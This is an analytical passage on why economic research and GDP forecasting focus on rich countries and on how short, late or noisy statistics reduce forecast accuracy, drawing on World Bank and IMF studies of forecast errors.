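In *U.S. and them*, Das, Do and colleagues (2013) sorted 76,046 empirical economics papers from 1985 to 2005 by the country they studied. They found more papers on richer and more populous countries. To see whether data explained this, they compared countries while holding constant data quality, governance and use of English. Richer countries still had more research, with an elasticity of 0.32. If two countries are alike in these other respects but one is 10 percent richer, it has about 3 percent more research. If it is ten times richer, it has about twice as much. Das and colleagues' 2009 working paper had put the elasticity at 0.37.

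*Too little knowledge is a dangerous thing*, a World Bank blog post, gives 36,649 papers on the United States between 1985 and 2004, nearly half of the total, compared with 20 on Niger, five on Benin and four on Burundi. Income and population account for most of these differences. The United States has about as many papers as one would expect for its size and income, and so do most countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

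The elasticity of 0.32 is evidence that data don't explain everything, since countries with equally good data but different incomes still get different amounts of research. Data may still matter a lot, and Das and Do found that better data go with more publications. Any measure of data quality is also imperfect, so some of the effect attributed to wealth may come from differences in data that the measure missed.

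Das and Do also tried a more direct test. They compared the number of publications in the ten years before and after each country first released a large household survey, such as the Demographic and Health Surveys, which many researchers use to study poverty and health. If missing data were holding research back, publications should have risen after the release. They found no association between the release and the number of publications or its trend, and concluded that data are "perhaps not the most important issue".

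That result may not carry over to forecasting. A household survey is useful as soon as it is released, but a new quarterly GDP series is of little use to a forecaster until it has accumulated for years. After ten years it would have 40 quarters, fewer than any of the recent papers used. Even if the new series led to more forecasting research, the papers could appear after a ten-year window had closed.

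*Missing Evidence* (Stacy, Kitzmüller and colleagues, 2024) gives more support to the data explanation. It estimates how many articles on each country use data, in a collection of more than a million open-access articles from all fields. People classified 3,500 articles, and a computer model learned from these to classify the rest. The model's count for each country had a correlation of 0.99 with the human count. The number of articles using data rose with a country's income per person, its population and the quality of its statistical system. Data on regions within a country seemed to be especially important.

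Stacy and colleagues then compared each country's research with its score on the World Bank's Statistical Performance Indicators. In a post, the World Bank's *Missing evidence*, they sorted countries into four groups:

| | Little research using data | Much research using data |
|---|---|---|
| **Little data** | Data deserts | Data oases |
| **Much data** | Data swamps | Data lakes |

Missing data isn't the only obstacle. Some countries have good statistics that few researchers analyse ("swamps"), while others are well studied despite poor statistics ("oases"), because researchers can collect their own data or make do with little. Stacy and colleagues still conclude that many low-income and lower-middle-income countries would benefit most from producing more data, while many upper-middle-income and high-income countries would benefit most from making more use of the data they have.

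This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the classification can't show whether better data would lead to more research. A country in the desert group, which has little data and little research, might move into the swamp group if its data improved. A high score also doesn't guarantee timely GDP figures.

Forecasting probably depends on official data more than most research does. An economist who studies schools in Niger can run a survey there, but a forecaster can't go back and collect 15 years of the country's quarterly GDP. The forecaster has to use what the statistical office compiled or estimate the missing figures. Das and colleagues' results therefore probably understate how much missing data matters for forecasting.

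Obie Porteous found a different explanation for the uneven research on Africa. In a draft of his paper, which the blog Marginal Revolution summarized in 2020, five countries with 16 percent of Africa's population accounted for 45 percent of economics articles on the continent and 65 percent of those in the top five journals. The final version, *Research Deserts and Oases* (Porteous, 2022), reports that five factors explain 93 percent of the variation between countries: peacefulness, political institutions, tourist arrivals, English as an official language, and population.

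These factors suggest that economists study countries where they can travel safely and speak the language, and none of them is a measure of data. But peaceful, well-governed countries also find it easier to hold censuses and pay statisticians, so Porteous's factors may partly reflect good data. Ease of travel should also matter less for forecasting, because a nowcaster in Washington can model Benin without going there, though Benin's statistics would be a larger obstacle.

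### Journals, authors and editors

Journals may discourage research on poor countries even where the data are good. Das and colleagues found that papers about the United States were 2.5 percentage points more likely to appear in the top five economics journals than papers about other countries, after allowing for the authors' institutions and fields. Only 1.5 percent of papers on other countries appeared in those journals. An economist who needs a top publication to get a permanent post therefore has a reason to write about the United States.

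Yet this probably isn't the main reason for the gap in forecasting. The 2008 paper that introduced nowcasting to economics appeared in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*, which isn't one of the five, and few forecasters can expect to publish in those five, whichever country they study. In second-tier general journals, Das and colleagues found no advantage for papers on the United States, though papers on the United Kingdom and Europe had a large advantage.

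Where economists work may matter more than missing data. In *The Global Distribution of Authorship in Economics Journals*, Aigner, Greenspon and Rodrik (2021) examined articles published in economics and business journals since 1980. They found that the share of authors based in low-income countries was about a tenth of those countries' share of world output. An economist in Madagascar is more likely than one in Boston to know which Malagasy figures to trust and to care about the country's growth next quarter.

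Local authors also find it harder to publish well. Aigner and colleagues found that articles by authors in developing countries were far less likely to appear in top journals than articles by others with the same number of citations. The real disadvantage may be larger, because economists cite authors in developing countries less often, so an article from Kenya may have to be better than an American one to get as many citations.

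Editors are concentrated in rich countries as well. According to *Who are the gatekeepers of economics?* (2023), the United States has 33.6 percent of the seats on the editorial boards of economics journals but only 20.8 percent of the economists registered with RePEc, an online index of the field. This doesn't prove that editors reject papers because of the country studied. American editors may find it easier to judge a paper on the United States, or to see why their readers would want it.

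When research moves to new countries, its subjects are slow to change. *The Geography of Science* (Nagaraj and Yao, 2026) covers 44 million publications from all the sciences. The United States' share fell from 40 percent in 1980 to 15 percent in 2022, while China's rose from almost nothing to 32 percent. Still, 40 percent of breakthrough publications were on American topics. If economics follows the same pattern, training more forecasters in poor countries will help, but some of them will study the United States.

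### Who pays for forecasts

Investors pay for forecasts of the economies they invest in. Now-Casting, a company founded by some of the economists who developed nowcasting, says it has models for 34 of the world's largest economies, which together produce more than 85 percent of world GDP. It adds new countries each year, but each one increases that share by less than the last. A bank with nothing invested in Burundi has no reason to pay for a nowcast of Burundi's GDP, even if the data are good.

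Das and Do suspected that readers' interests also affect what academics study. They compared the countries that economists write about with those in *New York Times* articles and found much the same distribution. They called the idea "wild speculation" and left it out of their paper. A country's wealth and population probably increase its coverage in both, so the similarity doesn't show that economists choose countries to please newspaper readers.

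Governments and international organizations can pay for research that investors and journals neglect. Das and Do found that the amount of World Bank research on a country depended less on the country's wealth than the amount of academic research did, and that the link between wealth and World Bank research was weakening. World Bank staff later compared the Bank's working papers with other research and found that the Bank's papers fill some of the gaps for low- and middle-income countries but do not fully correct the bias.

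The recent forecasting papers fit this pattern. Each involved a public institution with a practical reason to want the forecast, and none depended on investors. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office supported the papers on Kenya and on low-income countries generally. South Korea's finance ministry also supported Akbal and Giannone's work. Polo and colleagues expanded an analysis that IMF staff prepared for a 2023 meeting of Gulf finance ministers and central bank governors. The Inter-American Development Bank published the Bahamas paper, and the economists who modelled Madagascar worked for its finance ministry.

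Staff and budgets also limit what governments can do for themselves. Kearns reports that central banks in developing countries may be unable to hire enough economists, statisticians and data scientists or to give them powerful computers. Some countries therefore have data that nobody has time to use. IMF advisers in Kenya found that the central bank had not combined the results of its past business surveys into a time series, so a forecasting model couldn't use them.

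Data and demand probably matter at different stages. Without a long quarterly series, an economist can't build and test a standard national model, even with funding. Once the series exists, whether anyone models the country depends more on its size, investors' interest and whether a donor or central bank wants the result. The poorest countries usually lack both data and demand, so the published papers can't show how much of the gap each one causes.

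### Can research create data?

Research may also lead to better data. Das and Do suggested, as one explanation of their survey result, that governments and donors may collect data on a country once researchers start working on it. If so, the correlation between good statistics and plentiful research exaggerates how much improving the statistics alone would increase research.

Efforts to improve forecasts could plausibly lead a country to improve its data. A central bank that builds a nowcasting model soon learns which series it lacks, and it has more influence over other government offices than a foreign academic does. In Kenya, IMF advisers who came to improve the central bank's forecasting system recommended changes that would also improve its data. They advised the bank to keep a register of the firms it surveys, process the answers automatically, turn past results into a time series and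 expand its database of early indicators.

Researchers could test whether missing data explains the gap by counting forecasting papers on each country before and after it began publishing quarterly GDP, allowing perhaps 15 years for the series to grow. Countries that started because the IMF or a donor offered help would be the most informative, since existing research is less likely to have prompted them to start. A rise in papers would support the data explanation. If there were no rise, better statistics alone would probably not be enough to attract more research.

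## How does missing data make a forecasting model worse?

An economist who models a country with poor statistics has fewer observations, and many of them are late or wrong. Some of the resulting loss of accuracy is easy to calculate in advance, but some never shows up in tests because the data that would reveal it don't exist.

### Too few observations

Forecasters usually fit an equation by least squares: they choose the coefficients that make the sum of squared errors over past periods as small as possible. A few unusual events can distort the coefficients in a short record, which adds to the error of every forecast. If the equation has the right form and its predictors follow a normal distribution, the expected squared forecast error is

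noise variance × (T + 1)(T − 2) ÷ [T × (T − k − 2)]

Here T is the number of observations and k is the number of predictors. The noise variance is the average squared error that would remain if the forecaster knew the true coefficients. Stein and Darlington developed the underlying formula independently in the 1960s, according to Brooks and Barcikowski (2012), in *The PEAR Method for Sample Sizes in Multiple Linear Regression*. It multiplies the noise variance by these amounts:

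| Predictors | 30 observations (30 years of annual data) | 40 observations (10 years of quarterly data) | 120 observations (30 years of quarterly data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.26 | 1.18 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.61 | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 3.62 | 2.16 | 1.21 |

With 20 predictors and 40 observations, a forecaster should therefore expect an RMSE 47 percent above the unavoidable minimum (the square root of 2.16 is 1.47). With 120 observations, the expected RMSE is 10 percent above the minimum.

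The same model will look accurate on past data. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) gives the expected squared error on the fitted data as the noise variance × (1 − number of coefficients ÷ number of observations). An equation with 20 predictors and a constant has 21 coefficients, so with 40 observations its expected squared error on past data is about 0.48 times the noise variance, and its error on new data is more than four times as large as its error on past data. The model is overfitting, because its coefficients match random variation in the sample that won't recur.

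Predictors with no relation to growth can still seem to explain it. A formula in *The Parameters of Cross-Validation* (Herzberg, 1969) implies that 20 such predictors would, on average, account for 51 percent of the variation in growth over 40 quarters.

Part of the added error arises because a new quarter brings a combination of indicator values that the sample didn't contain, which makes errors in the coefficients matter more. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) gives a formula for this part. With 40 observations, it adds 2 percent of the noise variance to the squared error if the model has five predictors and 55 percent if it has 20.

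An extra predictor is therefore worth including only if it removes more than 1/(T − k − 2) of the remaining noise variance. For a model that already has five predictors, the threshold is 3 percent with 40 observations and 0.9 percent with 120.

If a model's noise variance is 1 with five indicators and 0.9 with ten, using all ten lowers the expected squared error from 1.05 to 0.99 when there are 120 observations, but raises it from 1.18 to 1.25 when there are only 40. The same indicators can therefore improve forecasts for a rich country with a long data record and worsen them for a poor country with a short one. Breiman and Freedman (1983), in *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?*, showed that the best number of predictors is a small fraction of the number of observations.

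In *Overcoming Data Sparsity*, an IMF study of sub-Saharan Africa, Barhoumi, Choi and colleagues (2022) warn that extra predictors can make a model worse where GDP records cover only about ten years. In their test on Nigeria, least squares had an RMSE of 8.3, compared with 4.6 for a random walk, though the test covered only about four quarters, during the pandemic.

The formula probably understates the problem for year-on-year growth rates because it treats observations as independent. Consecutive quarterly figures share three of their four quarters of growth, so 40 of them contain less information than 40 independent observations.

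### Why flexible models need more data

A linear equation with ten predictors has 11 coefficients, while a small neural network that passes them through one layer of eight nonlinear units has 97 parameters. The extra parameters let the network represent thresholds and interactions between predictors, but they also give it many more ways to fit noise.

*Modern modelling techniques are data hungry* (van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg, 2014) compared classical and flexible models at different sample sizes, using large artificial datasets built from the records of patients with cancer or head injuries. It measured sample size in events per variable, the number of deaths or other outcomes of interest for each predictor.

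*Development and Validation of Two Prediction Models for 72-Hour Mortality* summarizes results showing that logistic regression, a classical method, was about as accurate on new data as on its training data once it had 20 to 50 events per variable. Neural networks needed about 200 to 250. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, still performed much better on their training data than on new data at 200.

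A model with ten predictors has four observations per predictor if it is trained on ten years of quarterly GDP. The medical thresholds for predicting deaths don't carry over exactly to forecasting growth, but four is far below 200.

Economic evidence on very short records is mixed. In *Recursive deep learning framework for forecasting the decadal world economic outlook*, Wang, Beard and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks separately on 13 countries, using annual data from 1980 to 2010 for all but Russia. For Canada, an LSTM, a type of neural network designed for sequences, had an error of 0.17 on the training data and 0.44 on the test data, with the data scaled from 0 to 1. A simple linear model that predicts several series from their past values had a test error of 0.13.

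For Australia, however, a different version of the LSTM beat both traditional models. Each example covered seven years, four as input and three to predict, so the 31 years of data contain only 25 overlapping examples and the nine test years contain three. With so few examples, much of the ranking could be luck.

Rich countries also have this problem. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) describes its Canadian sample of 172 observations as relatively short, a particular concern for deep learning. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, had far more data, with 130 monthly indicators for the United States starting in 1960. They forecast the next month's change in the unemployment rate using models whose complexity ranged from 0 (the forecast barely changes) to 1 (the model fits past data almost perfectly).

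In the test on data from 2000 onwards, the average absolute error at complexity 0.2 was about 6 percent smaller than that of a naive forecast that ignored the indicators, a difference small enough to be due to chance. At complexity 1, the error was about 50 percent larger than the naive forecast's.

Flexible models can cope with less data if the forecaster constrains them, usually through shrinkage, which penalises large coefficients and so pulls them towards zero. This introduces some bias but makes the forecasts less sensitive to random variation in the sample, and the total error often falls. Chi and colleagues found that shrinkage was essential, while allowing for nonlinear relationships helped only a little.

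The forecaster still has to choose the strength of the penalty, usually by trying several values on data kept out of the fitting. Chi and colleagues had 20 years of monthly data for this step alone. A forecaster with 40 quarters of GDP may be able to hold out only four, and which model does best over four quarters is mostly luck. If 30 models all had a true RMSE of 1 and their errors were unrelated, the best of them would typically have a measured RMSE of about 0.35 over four quarters. Real models make similar errors to one another, so the gap between measured and true RMSE is smaller in practice, but Barhoumi and colleagues chose among more than 30 types of model using the last 5 to 15 percent of each record.

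Very large models sometimes forecast well despite having more parameters than observations. This is surprising because least squares forecasts get worse as the number of predictors approaches the number of observations. With 37 predictors and 40 observations, the expected squared error is 39 times the noise variance. But once the parameters outnumber the observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the past perfectly, and a forecaster can pick the set with the smallest coefficients.

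In *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo (2026) trained models to forecast US inflation, income, industrial production and unemployment. They used 399 months of data and gradually added predictors. The forecast error rose sharply as the number of parameters approached 399, then fell again as the number increased further, a pattern known as double descent.

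The error falls again because the model spreads the noise over many small coefficients. This works well only if a few common movements drive most of the predictors and the remaining noise is of similar size in each series. Carriero and colleagues had only 122 series, so they went past 399 parameters by adding artificial copies of the data, which contain no new information. They concluded that having many parameters does not help in itself. The benefit comes from the common structure in the data, which is probably weaker in low-income countries, as Danov and colleagues argued.

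### Predictors with the wrong sign

A short record can also make a useful predictor appear to have the opposite effect. Barhoumi and colleagues considered using the euro area's purchasing managers' index, a monthly business survey, to predict growth in African countries. Stronger European demand should help African exporters. But the data covered only about ten years, in which the euro area's crisis came around 2012 and the fall in commodity prices hit sub-Saharan Africa in 2015 and 2016. European businesses were therefore pessimistic while some African economies were growing well, and more confident when those economies slowed. A model fitted to these years could predict slower African growth as Europe recovered from the pandemic.

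Made-up numbers show how this happens:

| Year | Survey index | Growth (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 6 |
| 2 | 47 | 5 |
| 3 | 52 | 3 |
| 4 | 53 | 2 |

Least squares gives a slope of −0.51, so each extra point on the index lowers predicted growth by about half a percentage point. If the index then jumps to 58 in a strong recovery, the model predicts growth of −0.4 percent.

Chance alone can produce the same error. If an indicator's true correlation with growth is 0.3, its correlation in a sample of 40 independent observations will be negative about 3 percent of the time. With ten observations it will be negative about 20 percent of the time, so a forecaster with ten such indicators should expect about two of them to have the wrong sign. Ten years of quarterly data give 40 year-on-year growth rates, but these overlap and so are not independent, which puts the probability of a wrong sign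 somewhere between 3 and 20 percent.

Economists can drop a predictor if the sign of its coefficient makes no sense. But they need to know the right sign beforehand, which is harder for an indicator such as the oil price, because a rise helps oil exporters and hurts oil importers.

### Errors in the published figures

The calculations so far assume that the data are accurate. If an indicator contains random errors, least squares underestimates its effect:

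estimated effect = true effect × signal variance ÷ (signal variance + error variance)

If the errors in a measured indicator vary as much as its true values, the estimated effect is half the true one.

Suppose each extra point of import growth goes with 0.5 points of GDP growth. True import growth has a variance of 4, and everything else that affects GDP growth contributes a variance of 1. With perfect import data, the forecast's error variance is 1. If errors in the customs figures for imports also have a variance of 4, the estimated effect falls to 0.25 points and the forecast's error variance rises to 1.5.

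The smaller estimate is the best one to use with those noisy figures. It becomes a problem when data quality changes. If the customs office eliminates its errors, the old model's error variance falls to 1.25, but the forecaster has to refit the model to lower it to 1.

Using an estimate from a country with better data gives worse forecasts than estimating the effect from the country's own noisy data. A forecaster who applies the true effect of 0.5 to the noisy import figures gets an error variance of 2, no better than predicting average growth every year.

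Errors in GDP itself affect both a model and its measured accuracy, because forecasters use GDP to fit the model and to score it. With accurate GDP data, a model with five predictors, 40 observations and a noise variance of 1 has an expected squared error of 1.18. If random errors in published growth also have a variance of 1, the coefficients become less reliable, and the expected squared error rises to 1.36 against true growth and 2.36 against the published figures. Most of the increase in measured error comes from the scoring, so a model can be much better than it appears in tests.

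The same errors can make a model look better against a random walk. If both would predict true growth with an error variance of 1, errors in published growth with a variance of 1 raise the model's error variance to 2. They raise the random walk's to 3, because its forecast contains the error in the last published figure and the new figure adds another. Theil's U is then 0.82 (the square root of 2/3), although the model is no better at predicting the economy.

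Errors in GDP figures are not always random. Bhutan's statisticians build their quarterly accounts from certain indicators, and a model that uses the same indicators will probably predict the published figures well. But its measured accuracy will partly reflect how closely it reproduces the statisticians' method.

### Old information and missing indicators

Publication delays force a forecaster to predict further ahead. How much this worsens the forecast depends on how long shocks to growth last. In the table below, half of any departure from average growth carries over into the next year, and new shocks have a variance of 1. The model uses the true average and the true rate at which shocks fade.

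| Years since the last known figure | Model's RMSE | Random walk's RMSE | Theil's U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.53 | 0.75 |

The model becomes less accurate as its information ages, yet its Theil's U improves. Once its information is three years old, the model is hardly better than a forecast of average growth every year. In October 2025, forecasts for 2026 had to bridge a gap of at least three years in 13 economies with only annual data.

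Timely indicators could reduce the error by showing what has happened since the last GDP figure. If monthly trade data explained half the variance of the current year's shock, the RMSE one year ahead would fall from 1 to 0.71. A longer GDP record can't replace the trade data, because past growth contains no information about a new shock.

An indicator with a short history shortens the sample for the whole model, because ordinary least squares needs a value for every series in every quarter. Adding an indicator that began five years ago cuts a ten-year sample in half. Going from four predictors and 40 observations to five predictors and 20 observations raises the multiplier in the formula from 1.15 to 1.45, so the new indicator would have to remove more than 21 percent of the noise variance to improve the forecast. Barhoumi and colleagues cited a similar difficulty with Google's index of people's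 movements, which might have helped to track lockdowns but began only in early 2020.

Filling gaps with the last known value can hide a turning point. In part of their work, Barhoumi and colleagues assumed that countries with no growth figure for the first quarter of 2021 had grown at the same rate as in their last available quarter. This assumption does little harm when growth is steady. But if the last figure is −5 percent and the economy has since recovered to 1 percent growth, the filled-in figure is 6 percentage points too low.

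### Breaks in the series

Rebasing can put a false growth rate into a country's record if a series joins figures from before and after a change like Sierra Leone's. In a short sample, one such rate can distort the average. If 19 annual growth rates are 4 percent and the false one is 63 percent, the average is almost 7 percent. A model that forecasts a return to average growth will then be about 3 percentage points too high.

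A false growth figure can do more damage when the model includes predictors. Least squares minimizes the sum of squared errors, so an error of 59 points on the false figure counts as much as errors of 2 points on 870 other figures. Any indicator that happened to be high in the same year will therefore seem to have a large effect on growth.

A forecaster can avoid the false figure by calculating each growth rate from two years on the same basis, but the relationship between an indicator and GDP may still change. If rebasing cuts manufacturing from 20 to 10 percent of measured GDP, a 10 percent rise in factory output adds 1 percentage point to growth instead of 2. A model fitted to data from both sides of the break will estimate an effect between the two, which is too high for the new series.

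Using only the new series avoids this but discards most of the sample. With Sierra Leone's six annual growth rates, the formula multiplies the noise variance by 1.56 for one predictor, 2.33 for two and 4.67 for three. With four predictors it gives no finite value.

### Data that are missing for a reason

Short samples and random errors make forecasts less precise. Gaps that depend on how the economy is doing, like Venezuela's during its collapse, can make forecasts consistently too high or too low. If a country grows by 3 percent a year for 16 years and shrinks by 10 percent a year in four others that it never reports, its published average growth is 3 percent and its true average is 0.4 percent. A model fitted to the published years would overestimate growth and would have no data on how the economy behaves in a collapse.

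The same bias can arise between countries. Countries that publish quarterly GDP tend to be richer than those that don't, and may respond differently to the same event. Suppose a fall in world trade cuts growth by 2 percentage points in the countries that publish, but by only half a point in countries where most families grow their own food. A model trained only on the first group would predict too large a fall in growth for the second.

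Forecasters can correct for missing data if the gaps depend only on things they can observe. They might add income per person or farming's share of the economy to the model, so that each country's forecast relies more on similar countries that publish data. Statisticians call such data "missing at random", even though the gaps follow a known pattern. The correction fails if governments withhold figures because growth was bad, since the gap then depends on the missing number itself. It also works poorly if no country that publishes data resembles the one being forecast.

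An ordinary out-of-sample test can't detect the bias because it also uses only published figures. *Developing a Subdistrict-Level Economic Progress Index Using Geospatial Data* (2026) notes that nowcasting models that need official figures for training fail at very local scales, where those figures don't exist. National models have the same difficulty in economies that publish only annual figures.

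Barhoumi and colleagues left out Ethiopia because it had no quarterly GDP data, and used 11 countries with about three-quarters of sub-Saharan Africa's output to represent the whole region. Their regional nowcast is therefore reliable only if growth in the other countries is similar, which nobody can fully check without quarterly figures for all of them.

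## How much accuracy do countries with weak data lose in practice?

The IMF forecasts growth for almost all of its 190 members, and the World Bank does so for most developing countries. Both include countries whose statistics are too poor for a standard model. When economists compare these forecasts with the growth that countries later report, the errors are larger on average where data are weaker. But weak data often go together with war, small populations and unstable exports, which make growth hard to predict even with good statistics.

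### Errors in January forecasts

*Data Transparency and GDP Growth Forecast Errors* (Gatti, Lederman et al., 2023) examined the forecasts of that year's growth that the World Bank and the IMF published each January from 2010 to 2020. Across 141 mostly developing countries, the World Bank's forecasts were too high or too low by an average of 2.5 percentage points, and the IMF's by 2.7.

A few very large misses raise these averages. For the 126 developing countries in Gatti and colleagues' main analysis, the average errors were 2.4 and 2.6 points, but the median errors were 1.2 and 1.4. The World Bank's largest miss was 63.5 points.

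The forecasts were also too optimistic, exceeding actual growth by an average of 1.3 points at the World Bank and 1.5 at the IMF. Without 2020, when forecasters did not foresee the pandemic in January, the averages fall to 0.4 and 0.7. Optimism can do harm, because governments and businesses borrow more when they expect fast growth. Gatti and colleagues cite research by Paul Beaudry and Tim Willems, who found that overestimating annual growth by 1 point over three years lowers growth three years later by about 1 point.

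### Do better statistics go with smaller errors?

Gatti and colleagues then estimated how the size of the errors varies with the quality of a country's statistics. In simplified form, their equation is:

absolute error = a + b × log(capacity score) + controls + year effect

The absolute error is the size of the miss for one country in one year, whether the forecast was too high or too low. The capacity score is the World Bank's Statistical Capacity Index for the previous year. The controls are:

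- income per person
- population
- the size of that year's change in the prices of the country's commodity exports
- whether the country had an internal armed conflict that year
- whether growth in the previous year was at or above its ten-year median
- whether the country is in the Middle East or North Africa

The year effect captures shocks that hit every country at once, such as the pandemic.

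The estimated coefficient on the log score was −2.2 for the World Bank's forecasts and −2.4 for the IMF's. The log scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, so a country one standard deviation higher had errors 0.44 points smaller at the World Bank and 0.49 points smaller at the IMF. An increase of one standard deviation, for example from a score of 60 to 73, cuts the average error by a little under a fifth.

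These estimates are imprecise. The standard errors imply that the true difference for the World Bank could plausibly be anything from 0.9 points smaller to slightly larger. The 63.5-point miss also has a lot of influence. By the study's summary statistics, it alone accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the World Bank's absolute errors.

Gatti and colleagues also ran other versions of the regression. The table shows how much the errors change, in percentage points, when the log score is 0.2 higher. Over-optimism is forecast growth minus actual growth.

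| Version | Absolute error, World Bank | Absolute error, IMF | Over-optimism, World Bank | Over-optimism, IMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | −0.44 | −0.49 | −0.62 | −0.63 |
| With past volatility of growth added | −0.28 | −0.32 | −0.45 | −0.47 |
| With rule of law, political system, informal work and natural disasters added | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.31 | −0.29 |
| Without fragile and conflict-affected countries | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.28 | −0.25 |

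For absolute errors, the estimates in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from zero. The link between good statistics and smaller errors therefore depends heavily on fragile countries, where war or a weak government can damage both the statistics and the economy. Excluding these countries may also overcorrect, because they include many of those with the worst data.

The link between scarce data and optimistic forecasts is more robust. It gets weaker but stays statistically significant in all four versions, though only at the lenient 10 percent level when fragile countries are excluded. Forecasters may assume that a country is growing normally until data show otherwise, and where data are scarce, bad news arrives late or never.

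The variables in the version with the rule of law explain only 6.5 percent of the variation in the World Bank's absolute errors, compared with 34.5 percent in the main version. The political data end in 2018, so the version with the rule of law probably leaves out the pandemic year. Most of what the main version explains is probably the difference between 2020 and other years, which has little to do with a country's statistics.

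### What the capacity score can't show

The regression has no country fixed effects, which are separate constants for each country that remove the influence of anything about it that stays the same over time. Gatti and colleagues left them out because capacity scores change so slowly that the fixed effects would absorb most of the differences. The results therefore come mainly from comparing different countries and don't show that forecasts for a country improve when its statistics do. Any lasting trait that affects both statistics and growth could produce the same pattern.

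One of their tests gives a reason to suspect such a trait. They split the index into items that bear directly on GDP forecasts, items on other macroeconomic standards, and everything else, including censuses, health surveys and poverty data. The GDP items cover the age of a country's base year, its industrial production index and how often it publishes GDP growth. Only the group with censuses and surveys had a significant link with errors.

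Gatti and colleagues conclude that countries need to improve their whole statistical system. They also suggest that the GDP items vary too little to show an effect, although in their own summary statistics the log of this part of the index varies more than the log of the rest. Another possible explanation is that countries with effective governments tend to run regular censuses and health surveys and also have growth that is easier to predict. The index has no item for quarterly GDP, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost in a country that publishes only annual GDP.

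Other results fit the data explanation better. A log score 0.2 higher went with a World Bank error 0.44 points smaller for the current year, 0.25 for one year ahead, and about 0.2 for two years ahead, though the last estimate was not statistically significant. One would expect this pattern if good data mainly help forecasters see the current state of the economy.

Because the index leaves out rich countries, Gatti and colleagues repeated the regression with the newer Statistical Performance Indicators, which let them include 165 rich and poor countries over a shorter period. Better scores were again associated with smaller IMF errors, but not at a statistically significant level. Better scores were also associated with less optimistic forecasts, and this link was significant, though in one version of the regression only at the 10 percent level.

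Local knowledge might help forecasters inside a country make up for weak published data. Gatti and colleagues found no consistent difference in accuracy between local forecasters and those based elsewhere, including the IMF and the World Bank. They suggest that local forecasters' closer ties to their governments may offset their better information.

### Are poorer economies just more volatile?

Gatti and colleagues measured volatility as the standard deviation of a country's growth over the previous ten years. Countries with volatility one standard deviation higher had forecast errors about 1.1 points larger, three to four times the effect of a similar difference in statistical capacity. Adding volatility to the regression cut the estimated effect of capacity by about a third.

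The cut may be too large, because weak statistics can make growth look more volatile than it is. If true growth has a standard deviation of 2 points and random errors in the published figures have one of 1.5, measured volatility is 2.5 points. Some of the effect that the regression attributes to volatility could therefore come from poor data. But the main version probably attributes some of the effect of instability to weak statistics, so neither 0.28 nor 0.44 is a clean estimate of the accuracy lost to weak data.

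World Bank forecast errors were also larger for smaller countries, by about 0.43 points for each tenfold difference in population, or 0.28 points after controlling for volatility. Many economies with only annual data are small islands, so their size, rather than the lack of quarterly data, could explain some of their errors.

Commodity prices and conflict affected forecast errors less than one might expect. In the main version of the analysis, errors were 0.2 to 0.4 points larger when there was a conflict in the forecast year, but neither conflict nor commodity prices had a statistically significant effect. In the version that includes the rule of law, a one-standard-deviation commodity price shock added 0.2 points to the World Bank's errors and 0.3 points to the IMF's. These variables cover only shocks in the same year, so they leave out the lasting damage from earlier wars.

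Income does not explain the forecast errors either, since poorer countries in Gatti and colleagues' sample did not have systematically larger ones. The regression shows slightly larger errors in richer countries, but the difference could be due to chance. The Middle East and North Africa had the largest errors of any region, although it includes the wealthy Gulf states. Because the poorest countries have the weakest statistics on average, this result weakens the case that missing data is the main cause of the errors.

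### Rich and poor countries compared

*An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compares IMF forecasts for advanced and other economies from 2004 to 2017, using the median country's root mean squared error (RMSE) in each group.

| Group | Autumn forecast for the current year | Forecasts two to five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 0.7 | about 1.8 |
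| Emerging markets and low-income countries | 1.2 to 1.5 | slightly above 2 |

Forecast errors for the current year are about twice as large outside the advanced economies, but errors for later years are only a little larger. Volatility alone is unlikely to cause this pattern. Forecasters have almost no data on a distant year, so their errors for it mainly reflect how much growth varies. But by October of the current year, forecasters of an advanced economy usually have preliminary GDP figures for the first half of the year, as well as data on jobs and industrial output. Forecasters of an economy that publishes only annual GDP have no official GDP figures for any part of the year.

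Celasun and colleagues left out 2009 and years with major natural disasters or cross-border wars, because nobody could have predicted these events. This probably makes poorer countries look more stable than they are, since disasters hit them harder. Fuel exporters show how much volatility can matter, with a median RMSE close to 2 for the autumn forecast of the current year and about 3.7 for three to five years ahead, well above the figures for other developing economies.

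Median forecast errors for emerging markets and low-income countries were very close, even though low-income countries have much worse statistics. Errors varied somewhat more among low-income countries.

Forecasts have improved since 1990 to 2003, with the median RMSE for all countries falling by about 0.7 points for the autumn forecast of the current year and about 0.3 points for forecasts four and five years ahead. Better data may have contributed, but so may calmer economies. Forecasts for Eastern Europe improved a lot, for example, because the earlier period included the collapse of the Soviet Union.

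### Forecasts for countries in crisis

The IMF also makes forecasts when it lends to a country in crisis. Eicher, Kuenzel and colleagues (2018), in *Forecasts in Times of Crises*, whose study appeared in a journal the following year, compared these with later outcomes. For GDP they used 110 loan programmes, 74 of them in low-income countries. They fitted this equation, along with controls for region and the 2008 financial crisis:

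actual growth = α + β × forecast growth

In a regression of actual growth on the IMF's forecasts, the intercept α should be 0 and the slope β should be 1 if the forecasts use all the available information. β was 1.07 outside low-income countries but only 0.48 in low-income countries. So if the IMF forecast 2 points more growth for one low-income country than for another, actual growth was only about 1 point higher on average.

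Random errors in the forecasts would have this effect. By the formula for noisy indicators, a slope of 0.48 would mean that about half the variation in the forecasts was noise. For a low-income African country outside the 2008 crisis, Eicher and colleagues' estimates imply that a forecast of 8 percent was typically followed by growth of about 7 percent, and a forecast of 3 percent by growth of about 4.5 percent. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts for low-income countries were not too high on average.

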